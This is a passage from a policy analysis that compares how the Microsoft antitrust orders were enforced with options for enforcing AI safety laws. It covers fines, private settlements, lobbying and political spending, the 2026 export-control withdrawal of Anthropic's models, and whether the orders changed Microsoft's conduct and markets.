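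In its *Statement on July 12 Fine Announced by European Commission* (2006), Microsoft defended itself by citing "the lack of clarity in the Commission's original decision" and saying it had made good-faith efforts for two years. The Commission replied that its decision had specified the required result and that Microsoft had seen all the expert reports on its documents. On prices, the EU's General Court held in 2012 that Microsoft could have worked out whether its rates were reasonable, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *General Court issues judgment on Microsoft compliance case*. The American contempt action of 1997 had failed because of ambiguity, but in Europe Microsoft bore the risk of unclear wording.

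The same court cut the penalty to €860 million. Agence Europe's *2008 Microsoft penalty payment upheld but reduced* (2012) explains that the Commission had allowed Microsoft to restrict the distribution of open-source products until September 2007, so it could not charge the full rate for a period when it had tolerated part of the conduct.

Microsoft's 2013 fine was for a programming oversight and came to about €37 for each of the 15 million users who did not see the choice screen. According to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2013), the law allowed a fine of up to 10% of the previous year's turnover, and this one was about 1%. The Commission took Microsoft's cooperation into account, but it also wanted to deter other companies from neglecting commitments they had offered in order to end an investigation. The fine was twice what Microsoft had paid for six months of inadequate documents,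 while the United States charged it nothing for a five-year delay over much the same documents.

### What moved Microsoft

The dates suggest that Microsoft responded more to the threat of penalties than to the penalties themselves. By May 2006 it had more than doubled its documentation staff in two months and committed to the rewrite, but it did not receive the first of these penalties until July.

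The prices followed a similar pattern. Microsoft first asked licensees for 3.87% of their product revenue for its patents and 2.98% for the secret information. The Commission formally objected in March 2007, and in May Microsoft cut the rates to 0.7% and 0.5% for sales in Europe but not elsewhere. Microsoft lost its court appeal that September. Five weeks later, it replaced the charge for the information with a flat fee of €10,000 and cut the patent rate to 0.4% worldwide. Shortly before the Commission's 2008 penalty decision, Microsoft announced that it would make the information free, though King & Wood Mallesons date this change to after the penalty.

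The fines were small beside the business they affected. A full year at €1.5 million a day would have cost Microsoft about $700 million, while its server and tools business sold nearly $10 billion a year. Agence Europe's *Commission imposes penalty payments on Microsoft* notes that the law allowed daily penalties of up to 5% of daily turnover. For Microsoft in 2006 that meant more than €4 million a day, so the Commission could have imposed larger fines. The threat may still have worked because the total grew every day and nobody could say when the fines would end.

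Fines alone probably would not have produced good documents. Microsoft told the American court in May 2006 that before the rewrite it had lacked the right resources and the right process. The threat of fines could make it find the resources, but to fix the process it needed a specification of what a good document should contain and engineers to test the results. The European trustee and the Technical Committee supplied these. The Justice Department also wanted the American and European documents to be as consistent as possible, so Microsoft could satisfy both authorities with largely the same work. If the authorities had demanded different formats, the extra pressure might have slowed Microsoft down.

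Kollar-Kotelly attributed the rewrite to mounting pressure from the plaintiffs and the court, but European penalties had also been accumulating against Microsoft for five months, and nobody can separate the two effects. The European threats and the lost appeal seem to have had the most influence on prices. The extensions kept the testers at work until the documents were good enough. The United States also had a little financial leverage from the 2006 royalty waiver, and in April 2009 Microsoft was still refunding the royalties due under 41 licences.

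### Lawsuits by competitors

Microsoft paid more to its rivals than to the Commission. American antitrust law lets private plaintiffs claim three times their losses and use a government's earlier victory as evidence. AOL, which had bought Netscape, sued within seven months of the 2001 appeal ruling.

| Company | Settlement | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| AOL Time Warner | May 2003 | $750 million |
| Sun Microsystems | April 2004 | $1.95 billion |
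| Novell | November 2004 | $536 million |
| Gateway | April 2005 | $150 million |
| IBM | July 2005 | $775 million |
| RealNetworks | October 2005 | $761 million |

These six settlements total about $4.9 billion, compared with roughly $3 billion for all the European fines. The settlement total overstates the cost of the antitrust claims, because Sun's share included $900 million for patent disputes and $350 million in advance royalties, and part of RealNetworks' payment was for future cooperation. But it also leaves out settlements with smaller companies and with the consumers who brought class actions in many states.

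The lawsuits made Microsoft pay for older conduct but did not enforce the 2002 judgments. A company that expects to make such payments has a reason to behave before any regulator acts. The settlements also weakened the Commission's case, because Novell and RealNetworks had helped the Commission against Microsoft and both withdrew from the European case when they settled. The Commission still won in 2007, but a regulator that depends on a company's rivals for technical evidence can lose their help when the company pays them to settle.

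Private lawsuits will probably do less to enforce AI safety laws than they did to enforce antitrust law against Microsoft. Rivals sued Microsoft because they had lost sales, but when a developer skips a safety test, usually no identifiable person loses anything. California's SB 53 leaves enforcement to the attorney general. People harmed by a model can sue under ordinary negligence law, but only after the harm, and they have to prove what caused it. Settlements can be large when victims and losses are easy to identify. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

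### Fines under the AI laws

SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is more.

Press reports put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at about $13 billion, or about $1.5 million an hour. European regulators would use the 2025 figure for a fine imposed in 2026.

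| Law | Maximum | Share of OpenAI's 2025 revenue | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | 0.008% | 40 minutes |
| RAISE Act, repeated violation | $3 million | 0.02% | 2 hours |
| EU AI Act | $390 million | 3% | 11 days |

If revenue keeps growing, the state fines will become an even smaller share of it, while the European maximum will rise with it. In 2006 the European Commission was fining Microsoft more for each day of delay than California can fine an AI developer for a whole violation.

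Suppose that skipping a required test lets a developer of this size release a model a week early, and that the early release raises that week's revenue by 1%, or $2.5 million. Even if the state is certain to catch the violation, a $1 million fine leaves the developer $1.5 million better off. If the maximum fine were $390 million, a 1% chance of paying it would amount to an expected fine of $3.9 million, which is more than the developer gains.

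This calculation leaves out embarrassment, which may matter more to a developer than a $1 million fine. A state could also try to count each missed report or untested model as a separate violation. But a legislature that wants the fine itself to deter should tie it to revenue or to the number of days the breach lasts. A daily fine would suit duties with a clear deadline, such as reporting an incident within 72 hours. It would suit vague duties less well, because a developer could end up owing a large fine while disagreeing in good faith about what the law required.

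### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used a far stronger tool, export controls, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's analysis of the new licensing system. No American or European authority took Windows off the market, even after a court found that parts of its design broke the law.

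The withdrawal lasted 19 days. If a developer with OpenAI's 2025 revenue had its sales cut by a tenth for that long, it would lose about $68 million, or 68 times California's maximum fine. Customers who had built products on the models would also suffer, though they had done nothing wrong.

Export controls were designed to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign buyers, and the law gives companies few ways to challenge them. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the department's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which courts usually use to review federal agencies' actions. A company can still argue that an order is unconstitutional or beyond the department's powers, but such cases are difficult, and a judge might not decide one within 19 days. A developer that needs the government's goodwill for its next release has another reason not to sue.

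| Tool | Speed | Proportion | Legal safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| European daily penalties | Eight months from the threat to the first bill | Rise with each day of delay, up to a cap | Prior warning, access to the expert reports, full review by a court |
| American extensions | About three and a half months when Microsoft objected | Last as long as the unfinished work, but can prolong rules the company has obeyed | Written arguments from both sides, published reasons, a right of appeal |
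| Withdrawal of Anthropic's models | Began and ended within 19 days | Removes the whole product and affects its customers | Very limited court review |

Fast enforcement matters more for AI than it did for Microsoft. While Microsoft's documents were late, its rivals lost sales, but nobody was in physical danger. If a developer discovers that its safeguards against helping with biological weapons do not work, eight months is too long to wait for a penalty decision. Extending supervision is also too slow on its own, because the model remains in use while the developer and its auditors work on the fault. A regulator could also limit the model during supervision, for instance by blocking its riskiest functions until an outside tester confirms the repair.

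A government therefore needs some power to order an immediate withdrawal, but export controls are a poor basis for it. An AI safety law could require the regulator to give the developer written reasons, in secret if necessary, and require a judge with the right security clearance to review the order within ten days. The order would lapse after 30 days unless the regulator produced new evidence. The EU's AI Act is closer to this model. It allows the Commission to discuss the problem with the developer before requiring a withdrawal, and to accept binding commitments instead. This process could be too slow in an emergency, so the Commission would need to be willing to skip the discussion when a model was already causing harm.

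## Lobbying and political spending under regulatory pressure

While fighting the antitrust cases, Microsoft built one of the largest lobbying operations in the technology industry. In 1995 the company had one lobbyist in Washington, who worked from a sales office in suburban Chevy Chase, according to *The Microsoft Playbook* (2000), a report by Common Cause, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. "I'm sorry we have to have a Washington presence," Bill Gates told the Washington Post in May 1995.

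### From one lobbyist to a Washington office

Since 1996, American companies have had to report what they spend on federal lobbying. They cannot give money directly to candidates for federal office, but Microsoft's political action committee (PAC) collected donations from employees and passed them on to candidates. The company could also give unlimited "soft money" to the political parties until Congress banned the practice in 2002.

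| Year | Federal lobbying | PAC and soft-money contributions in the two-year election cycle ending that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | No comparable records | $43,000 |
| 1996 | $1.2 million | $121,000 |
| 1997 | $2.1 million | – |
| 1998 | $3.7 million | $1.05 million |
| 1999 | $4.7 million | – |
| 2000 | $4 million to $6 million (estimate) | $2.3 million (first 18 months) |
| 2001 | $6.5 million | – |
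| 2002 | $6.5 million | $3.9 million |
| 2003 | $8.7 million | – |
| 2004 | $5.3 million (first half) | $1.6 million (PAC only, to mid-August) |
| 2007 | $9 million | – |

The figures up to mid-2000 come from Common Cause. Most of the later ones come from *Following Microsoft's Money* (Bekker, 2004), and the last lobbying figure comes from eWeek's *Microsoft Leads Tech Lobbying Pack*. The estimate for 2000 comes from subtracting the other years from two longer totals. Relpromax Antitrust (2002), an opponent of the settlement, counted $17.6 million of lobbying from 1997 to mid-2001, which leaves about $4 million for 2000. The total in Seattle Weekly's *How to Excel in D.C.* (2006), which uses figures from 2004 and includes outside firms, leaves about $6 million.

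Microsoft's lobbying spending rose by 80% in 1997, when the Justice Department took the company back to court, and by about another 75% in 1998, when the department filed the main suit. The case was only part of the reason, since Microsoft also lobbied on taxes, visas for foreign engineers and government software contracts, and other technology companies were increasing their spending. In the first half of 2001, Microsoft attributed only $300,000 of its lobbying spending, roughly a tenth, to the antitrust case. That figure understates its efforts to influence the case because it excludes political contributions and payments to sympathetic groups.

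By 2004 Microsoft had a 19-person government affairs office and had used dozens of outside firms. It hired lobbyists from both parties, including Kerry Knott, former chief of staff to the Republican House majority leader, and Ginny Terzano, former press secretary to Vice President Al Gore. A spokesman said the company's approach was to give 60% of its donations to the party with the majority in Congress and 40% to the other.

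Microsoft and its executives gave $286,542 in soft money in the week before Judge Jackson ruled against the company in April 2000. The money could not influence Jackson, but the next president would choose who ran the Justice Department. Microsoft had also hired the firm of Ralph Reed, an adviser to George W. Bush's presidential campaign. Reed's firm apologized after the New York Times revealed its plan to have Bush's supporters write to him in favour of Microsoft's position.

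### The attempt to cut the Antitrust Division's budget

In October 1999 the Washington Post reported that Microsoft and its allies were asking Congress to cut funding for the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. The Clinton administration had requested $114.3 million for the next fiscal year, enough to pay 360 lawyers and hire 18 more staff. According to CNNfn's *Microsoft vs. prosecution* (1999), Microsoft's lobbyists were reportedly trying to cut $9 million from that request. A company spokesman denied that Microsoft had a particular sum in mind but confirmed that it had complained to members of Congress about the department's handling of the case.

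The groups wanted Congress to adopt the House's allocation of $105.2 million rather than the Senate's $112.3 million, according to *Antitrust experts bash MS lobbying* (Bowman, 1999). A spokeswoman for Slade Gorton, a Republican senator from Microsoft's home state, said a cut would express "total dissatisfaction" with the department's handling of the case.

Congress gave the division $110 million, according to the Justice Department's *Appropriation Figures for the Antitrust Division*. That was $4.3 million less than the administration had requested but $8.4 million more than the year before, and the budget rose by another $10.8 million the year after. The campaign failed in its main aim, though it may have helped to trim the increase. Microsoft's opponents had lobbied for more funding. In March 1999 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that included several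 of Microsoft's rivals, joined a dozen public interest groups in asking the Senate for a substantial increase (CCIA 1999).

Even a failed attempt to cut the Antitrust Division's budget should worry the designers of a regulator. The division's lawyers also prosecuted price-fixing and reviewed mergers in other industries, so a cut meant to punish one case would have weakened enforcement against unrelated companies. An official choosing the next large case would also have had reason to think about the next budget.

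### Advocacy groups and letters from the dead

McCullagh (1999) reported in *How MS' Junket Paid Off* that some of the groups that lobbied for the budget cut, including the National Taxpayers Union and Citizens for a Sound Economy, had just returned from a trip to Redmond at Microsoft's expense. Common Cause reports that Microsoft gave the National Taxpayers Union more than $200,000 over two years and Citizens for a Sound Economy $380,000. Microsoft also paid $153,000 for newspaper advertisements in which 240 professors, who did not know who was paying, argued that antitrust cases hurt consumers.

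These groups generally favoured free markets and might well have opposed the lawsuit without Microsoft's money. The money let them voice their opposition more often and hid Microsoft's part in the campaign from readers.

The campaign that went furthest targeted the state attorneys general who had sued Microsoft alongside the Justice Department. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lobbyists Tied to Microsoft Wrote Citizens' Letters* (2001), Americans for Technology Leadership, a group that Microsoft partly funded, telephoned people and said it was conducting a poll. It then wrote letters for those who sympathized with Microsoft and mailed them the letters to sign, with stamped envelopes addressed to their attorney general, their members of Congress and President Bush. The group varied the wording, typeface and stationery colour so that the letters would look spontaneous.

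Officials noticed the coordination anyway. Four letters to Iowa's attorney general contained the same sentence about the "twin hallmarks of the technology industry". An earlier batch, from another group with Microsoft's support, had used identical text. In Utah, two of the letters bore the typed names of dead people, which relatives had crossed out before adding their own signatures, and another was supposedly from the non-existent city of "Tuscon, Utah". Minnesota's attorney general, Mike Hatch, wrote back to the senders to explain his case, and some of them apologized.

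Microsoft replied, with some justification, that its competitors had been running a political campaign against it for years. A month later Hopper (2001) reported that a lobbyist for those competitors had drafted a letter in which six attorneys general, none involved in the lawsuit, expressed concern about Windows XP. Oracle had also hired investigators who went through the rubbish of a pro-Microsoft group.

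The letters seem to have achieved little. Iowa, Minnesota and Utah were among the states that refused to join the November 2001 settlement. The evidence from South Carolina is less clear. Shortly before the 1998 election, Microsoft gave $25,000 to the state's Republican Party, and three weeks later the Republican attorney general, Charles Condon, withdrew from the lawsuit. His spokesman said Condon had not known about the gift. Condon attributed his withdrawal to AOL's agreement to buy Netscape, announced that November, which he took as proof that the market was competitive. The dates are consistent both with his explanation and with the gift having influenced him.

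### What Microsoft had to disclose

Judge Kollar-Kotelly reviewed the settlement under the Tunney Act, which grew out of a political scandal. The Nixon administration had settled an antitrust case against the conglomerate ITT, which had pledged $200,000 towards the Republican convention. The act therefore requires a defendant to describe its communications with "any officer or employee of the United States" about a proposed settlement. It exempts talks between the Justice Department and the company's counsel of record, the lawyers who formally represent it.

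Microsoft (2001) listed the almost daily negotiations that autumn and a meeting on 5 October to answer technical questions. After Judge Kollar-Kotelly asked what period the list covered, the company added a preliminary meeting in September. It listed no contacts with Congress.

Relpromax Antitrust also objected to the role of Charles Rule, who had run the Antitrust Division in the late 1980s and registered as a lobbyist for Microsoft in 1998. He told a Senate committee that he had been one of Microsoft's principal negotiators, but he became counsel of record only on 15 November 2001, nine days after the parties filed the settlement. If the exemption covered his work before that date, any lobbyist with a law degree could use it.

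In July 2002 Kollar-Kotelly, of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, accepted Microsoft's disclosure, though she thought it could have been fuller. She reasoned that "the United States" means the executive branch everywhere else in the act, and that only the executive can settle a government lawsuit. She also found no earlier case in which a defendant had disclosed contacts with Congress.

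CRN's *Judge Says Microsoft Does Not Have to Disclose Antitrust Lobbying Contacts* reported that John Tunney, the former senator who wrote the act, disagreed. In an affidavit that CCIA (2002) quoted, he said the disclosure rule was meant to stop defendants from winning through politics what they could not win in court. The judge's reading of the text is persuasive, but it leaves a large gap, because Congress can cut the budget of the department that settles lawsuits even though it cannot settle them itself. Microsoft had supported such a cut two years earlier.

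### Did lobbying produce the settlement?

A journalist whom CCIA commissioned to study Microsoft's political activity thought the settlement was a reward for it, and CCIA's *Microsoft/DOJ Settlement Clouded by Unprecedented Lobbying* (2002) presented it that way. The accusation is plausible but very hard to test, because within ten months a new administration took office, the appeals court ruled and the Justice Department changed its position.

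The appeal ruling of June 2001 best explains why the Justice Department gave up on breaking up Microsoft ten weeks later. The ruling had made any new breakup order harder to justify, whichever administration sought it. The department's *United States v. Microsoft Corporation* (2002) also justified settling on the ground that Microsoft's practices would probably continue for several more years if the litigation did.

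The ruling did not force the department to accept these terms, however, since nine states went on fighting after the same ruling. The change of administration may explain why the department settled. Bush's spokesman had said during the campaign that he stood for "innovation, not litigation", and Gates had said that a Republican administration would be "helpful". But Clinton's officials had also discussed rules of conduct with Microsoft during the failed mediation of early 2000, so they might have settled too. And the states won very little by holding out, which suggests that a tougher department would not have won much more. The comparison is imperfect, because the judge in the states' case had the department's settlement before her as a moderate alternative.

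Lobbying is the explanation that fits the timing worst. Microsoft's spending rose every year from 1996 to 1999, yet in that period the Clinton administration sued the company and won at trial, and it then asked for a breakup. If the money influenced the Justice Department, it did so only after the law and the department's leadership had both changed in Microsoft's favour. Microsoft's contributions probably did not bring about the change in leadership either, since 45% of them went to Democrats in the 2000 cycle.

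It is harder to rule out a smaller effect, such as lobbying that softened the wording of a clause or widened an exception without changing the decision to settle. Evidence of this would come from conversations between Microsoft and officials, and the company disclosed almost nothing about their content.

It is similarly hard to tell whether donations influenced the members of Congress who supported Microsoft in a later episode. After the European Commission fined the company in March 2004, Microsoft collected supportive statements from 33 members on its website, though these did not change the fine. Bekker found that 31 of the 33 had received money from Microsoft's PAC in the last three election cycles. The political scientist Quin Monson told him that the money might have come first, or Microsoft might have supported politicians who already agreed with it. By Relpromax's count, Microsoft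 contributed to the campaigns of 162 of the 535 members of Congress in 2001 alone, so many of those who said nothing about the fine had received money too.

### Making peace and asking for laws

Microsoft lobbied more after the settlement. Its lobbying spending rose by a third in 2003, which Terzano, by then its spokeswoman, attributed partly to work on a federal anti-spam law. In 1998 the head of its Washington office had complained about competitors' "hired guns" and their campaign for regulation, but by 2003 he employed many lobbyists himself and was asking for some regulation.

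The antispam law that Congress passed in December 2003 helped Microsoft's email customers. It also overrode most state antispam laws, including a stricter California law that was about to take effect. In 2005 Microsoft's general counsel, Brad Smith, called for a comprehensive federal privacy law that would also override state laws. A company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer one national law that it helped write to a different law in each state.

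Microsoft's settlements with rivals also had political benefits. Ed Black, the president of CCIA, told Bekker in 2004 that a PAC of $1 million or $2 million was "a pittance for Microsoft to protect its monopoly". That November CCIA settled with Microsoft, withdrew from the European case and admitted the company as a member. The Financial Times reported that Microsoft had paid the association nearly $20 million, and that almost half went to Black.

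By 2008 Microsoft was lobbying against a competitor, opposing Google's plan to sell advertisements alongside Yahoo's search results. Microsoft spent nearly as much on lobbying in the third quarter as Google did in nine months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft a giant in lobbying*. Google dropped the plan in November after the Justice Department threatened to sue.

### AI developers in the 2026 elections

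Microsoft had only one lobbyist when it was twenty years old. Frontier AI developers started lobbying at a much younger age. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending less than $300,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and about $3 million in 2025. Meta reported more than $26 million in 2025 and Google more than $10 million, though both lobby on many subjects besides AI.

These sums are not extraordinary for the two younger companies, since Microsoft's $2.1 million in 1997 would be worth more than $4 million in 2025. The election money is much larger. Since 2010, companies and individuals have been able to give unlimited amounts to "super PACs", which may campaign for or against candidates as long as they do not coordinate with them. Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours light national regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers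 were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. By comparison, Microsoft's contributions in the first 18 months of the 2000 election cycle were worth just over $4 million in today's money.

Meta set up its own committees to support candidates at the state level, where most American AI laws have originated. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Microsoft has kept roughly to its earlier pattern of political giving. Citation Needed, which tracks technology companies' political spending, counts $2.3 million in Microsoft contributions to 301 recipients in the 2026 cycle.

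Anthropic's gift was meant to help elect people who wanted to regulate the company, which has no real parallel in Microsoft's history before 2002. Anthropic's critics suspect that it wants rules that would burden its competitors more. Whether or not they are right, a regulator faces a similar problem, because the lawmakers who set the regulator's budget and powers may owe their seats partly to one of the companies it supervises, or fear that company's rival.

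Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. A legislator cannot ignore millions of dollars of hostile advertising the way officials could recognize and ignore the letters that Microsoft's allies sent to attorneys general. Other legislators considering a similar bill will notice the advertising too, even if the target wins.

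### The fight over pre-emption

Much of this money concerns pre-emption, the power of Congress to override state laws with federal law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. An attempt that autumn to put pre-emption into the annual defence bill also failed.

In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Illinois passed its audit requirement seven months later. But the department, which sued Microsoft together with the states in 1998, now has a unit for suing states over their AI laws.

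Developers have a reasonable argument for a national rule. A model is the same product in California and Illinois, and a small company may struggle to follow several sets of reporting deadlines. OpenAI has made this case. Anthropic has also said it would prefer a federal standard, but it opposed the ten-year ban because there was no federal standard to replace the state laws. That objection seems right. The antispam law at least replaced the state rules it removed with a national one, whereas the 2025 ban would have left most of the field unregulated.

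### Protecting an overseer

The budget fight of 1999 suggests that a regulator's money should not depend on a yearly vote. Charging the industry a fee does not by itself end that dependence. Fees from companies planning mergers paid for the Antitrust Division's entire budget in fiscal 2000, but Congress still decided how much the division could spend. In fiscal 2026 the division expected fees to exceed its appropriation by about $133 million. An AI regulator would be safer if the law set a fee by formula, such as a small share of each large developer's revenue, and let the regulator spend the money without further approval.

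A legislature can always change a funding formula. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve so that it doesn't have to ask Congress every year, but in 2025 Congress changed the law and cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half. A formula still helps because opponents have to pass a new law in public, whereas in 1999 they could ask for the lower of two figures already under consideration.

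Disclosure could improve on the Tunney Act at little cost. While a regulator is investigating a developer or negotiating with it, the developer should publish its contacts about the matter with both the executive and the legislature, along with its payments to groups that lobby on the same subject. An entry might read as follows, with invented details:

> On 12 May, a consultant we pay met an aide to Senator A and asked for a cut in the regulator's testing budget. This year we have also given $50,000 to Group B, which wrote to the senator about the same budget.

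Microsoft's disclosure had no entries like this. Publishing them would let a judge or a journalist compare what a company asked for with what it got, without stopping anyone from lobbying, which the US Constitution protects. The exemption for lawyers should cover only those who were counsel of record at the time of the conversation.

The strongest protection against political pressure in the Microsoft case was probably the number of enforcers. When the Justice Department settled, nine states could still go to court, and in 2008 some of them won an extension that the department opposed. Microsoft's allies understood this and criticized the states that held out. In FreedomWorks' *Non-Profit Groups Join to Blast State AGs over Microsoft Case*, the head of the National Taxpayers Union argued that continued litigation was the last thing the economy needed after the attacks of 11 September 2001.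 A company will find it harder to persuade ten governments than one, though it can still approach each separately, as South Carolina's withdrawal illustrates.

Several enforcers can share one set of rules. The federal antispam law of 2003 overrode most state antispam laws but let state attorneys general sue to enforce the federal law. Congress could do the same for AI by setting one national standard for safety frameworks and incident reports and letting the states enforce it. Developers would get the uniformity they ask for, and a change of administration in Washington could not end enforcement by itself. The effect would depend largely on how strict the standard was, and the super PACs would still have strong reason to fight over that.

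## Whether the orders changed Microsoft's conduct and its markets

The European Commission's 2004 decision required Microsoft to offer a version of Windows without Windows Media Player. Microsoft wanted to call it "Reduced Media Edition", but the Commission objected. Microsoft complied with the order, and the version went on sale in 2005 as Windows XP N, at the same price as the version with the player. *The Arc of Monopoly* (Picker, 2019) reports European sales of 1,787 copies without the player and 35.5 million with it over the same period, a ratio of about one to 20,000.

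An order can therefore work in one sense and fail in another, so three questions need separate answers. Did Microsoft stop doing what the order forbade? Did it do what the order required? Did its markets become more competitive?

| Instrument | Forbidden acts | Positive duties | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 decree | Per-processor licences ended, but Microsoft went on bundling its browser | Few | No visible effect |
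| 2002 judgments | Stopped, as far as anyone has shown | Mostly met, but the protocol documentation was about eight years late | More in browsers and media players, little in PC operating systems; the judgments' share of the credit is uncertain |
| 2004 European decision | Microsoft stopped withholding server information in 2007 | Met late, after further penalties | Few buyers for Windows without the player, and few new server products |
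| 2009 browser commitments | The Commission found no retaliation against PC manufacturers | Microsoft failed to show many users the choice screen for 14 months | Internet Explorer declined, but it declined as much in the United States |

### Whether the forbidden acts stopped

The 1995 decree ended the licences it targeted, which anyone could check by reading a contract, but it did little else. While the decree was in force, Microsoft committed most of the acts that the appeals court condemned in 2001. Bill Gates had said in July 1994 that none of the people running Microsoft's seven divisions would change what they did. "There's one guy in charge of licenses. He'll read the agreements," he added, in a remark Picker quotes.

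Microsoft's record under the 2002 judgments is much better. No court held Microsoft in contempt, but that is weak evidence by itself because the plaintiffs never asked for a contempt finding. Page and Childers note that Judge Kollar-Kotelly had counted six enforcement issues by 2008, besides the protocol documentation. The most serious was probably the dispute over desktop search in Vista, which concerned a new feature whose status was unclear rather than a return to the old practices.

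The complaint record supports the same conclusion. The Department of Justice received three complaints between mid-January and late April 2011, none of them substantive. The states received one substantive complaint, about protocol licensing, and took no action after meeting the people who made it. Microsoft received 32 complaints or inquiries in one month that spring, compared with only 17 in the first seven months of the judgments, and reported that none of the 32 concerned its duties under the judgments. People were certainly using the complaint channel, though presumably many of them had ordinary grievances about Microsoft's products.

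Microsoft probably could not have run another campaign like the one against Netscape without someone producing evidence of it. That campaign involved dozens of companies and left a long trail of contracts and emails, and now the Technical Committee, the Justice Department and rivals as well funded as Google were watching. A PC manufacturer that depended on Windows might still have kept quiet about a threat, even though the Technical Committee could keep its name confidential.

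The judgments also did not address some of the illegal conduct. Lopatka and Page (2023) point out in *The Microsoft Litigation's Lessons for United States v. Google* that the judgments contained no remedy for Microsoft's deception of Java developers, which the judge thought had ended, and did not require Microsoft to stop mixing browser code with Windows code. Microsoft could therefore obey every clause and still do something the appeals court had held unlawful.

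### Had Microsoft already changed?

Page and Childers write that by the time of the settlement talks, the government apparently believed Microsoft had already stopped most of the conduct at issue. The dates support this. In spring 1998 Microsoft waived some of the most restrictive terms in its contracts with internet companies, and in July 2001 it announced that manufacturers could remove the visible means of opening Internet Explorer from Windows. It began following the terms of the settlement in December 2001, eleven months before the court approved it. A comparison of Microsoft's conduct just before and just after the approval in November 2002 would therefore show little difference.

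But each of these changes happened around the time of an event in the litigation. The 1998 waivers came just before the government sued, the July 2001 announcement came two weeks after the appeal ruling, and the early compliance was part of the settlement. The lawsuit seems to have changed Microsoft's conduct, and the judgments then made it harder for the company to change back.

Microsoft also had less reason to misbehave by 2002, because it had already beaten Netscape and no longer needed exclusive deals against it. The first full release of Firefox in November 2004 and Google's move into desktop software tested the judgments harder. Microsoft competed with both and argued with the plaintiffs about Google, but nobody has shown that it threatened manufacturers for promoting either. The 2002 judgments deserve a good mark on the narrow question of whether the forbidden acts stopped, though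 it is impossible to say how much of the credit belongs to the lawsuit instead.

### What the licences produced

Microsoft met most of its positive duties under the 2002 judgments without much trouble. It posted its Windows royalties, licensed large manufacturers on uniform terms and ran its compliance programme. The exception was the duty to license its protocols, for which the documentation was long delayed.

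The duty was supposed to reduce users' dependence on Windows indirectly. An outside company would use the protocols to build a server that worked as smoothly with Windows PCs as Microsoft's own. Developers would then write programs for middleware on that server, and if enough of them did, users would depend less on Windows. The licensing figures show how far this process got.

| Date | Licensees | Licensees with products |
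|---|---|---|
| July 2003 | 4 | Not reported |
| February 2008 | 47 | 16 producing |
| April 2011 | 49 | 24 shipping |

In 2008 all the products did only specific server tasks. Six companies had taken licences for a general server, one that could do everything a Windows server could, but none had produced one, so the first step in the chain was still missing more than five years after the judgments began.

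Some of the states cited this as a reason to extend the judgments. Kollar-Kotelly disagreed, calling the duty "aspirational, rather than premised upon certain benchmarks". In her view, a court could remove an obstacle but could not promise that anyone would use the opportunity. Page and Childers agree with her on this, though they dispute much else in her reasoning. The drawback is that a duty with no benchmark can hardly fail, and if no number of licensees would have counted against it, a larger number would not have been evidence that it worked.

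Page and Childers say the numbers were low because most developers didn't need the protocols. A company could make its server work with Windows PCs by adding its own software to the PC, or by using standard protocols that Windows already supported. Fewer than ten companies a year signed up, even after Microsoft had cut the price, improved the documents and offered free technical help.

This is persuasive for the period up to February 2008, though bad documentation may have deterred some companies from asking for a licence. The later figures are much weaker evidence. From that month anyone could read the documents online, and a company needed a licence only if it wanted to use Microsoft's patents. Some of the protocols involved no patents, and some companies had rights to the patents through other agreements. The number of licensees could therefore stay the same while use of the documents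 grew. According to Microsoft's part of the Department of Justice report, 29 of the 49 licensees in 2011 had licences that required royalties, so some firms evidently thought the technology was worth paying for.

### Samba and the server market

The best evidence that the documents mattered comes from Samba, a free imitation of Microsoft's server software that programmers had been developing since the early 1990s. Samba's developers obtained a licence in December 2007 through a non-profit foundation, on terms the European Commission had won two months earlier. The licence included the server-to-server protocols, which Samba needed and which Microsoft's duty under the American order did not cover.

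In December 2012 the team released Samba 4, which could run the central system that checks passwords and permissions across an office of Windows PCs. Until then, offices that wanted Microsoft's version of that system had to run it on a Windows server. The team credited Microsoft's published documentation and its engineers' help. Samba 4 came closest to the general server product the American judge had hoped for. It was released ten years after the American judgments began and 19 months after they expired.

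Samba's history also limits how much can be credited to the orders. The project had already produced widely used file-server software without Microsoft's documentation, so the licence sped up work that would probably have continued anyway. But Microsoft's cooperation outlasted the American judgments. In April 2011 it was already planning joint laboratory sessions with Samba and the storage company NetApp for that autumn, and obligations outside the United States required it to keep the documents available for another nine years.

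The orders seem to have had little wider effect on the server market. *A Critical Appraisal of Remedies in the E.U. Microsoft Cases* found only limited entry by makers of rival server systems after the 2004 decision. In the American extension proceedings, some of the states argued that Microsoft had "consolidated its hold on the server market" during the judgments' first five years. Kollar-Kotelly treated this as irrelevant because the American case was about PC operating systems.

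### Did Microsoft have a reason to hold back information?

Page and Childers object that the protocol duty was meant to solve a problem nobody had proved. Microsoft's share of workgroup server operating systems rose from 20% at the start of 1996 to nearly 60% in 2001. A later econometric study, *Leveraging Monopoly Power by Degrading Interoperability* (Genakos, Kühn and Van Reenen, 2017), examined whether Microsoft would have gained by making rival servers work badly with Windows PCs.

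A company that sells Windows for nearly every PC should welcome good servers from any maker, because they make PCs more useful. Chicago School economists used this reasoning to argue that a monopolist has little to gain from taking over a neighbouring market, since it can already collect its profit in its own market.

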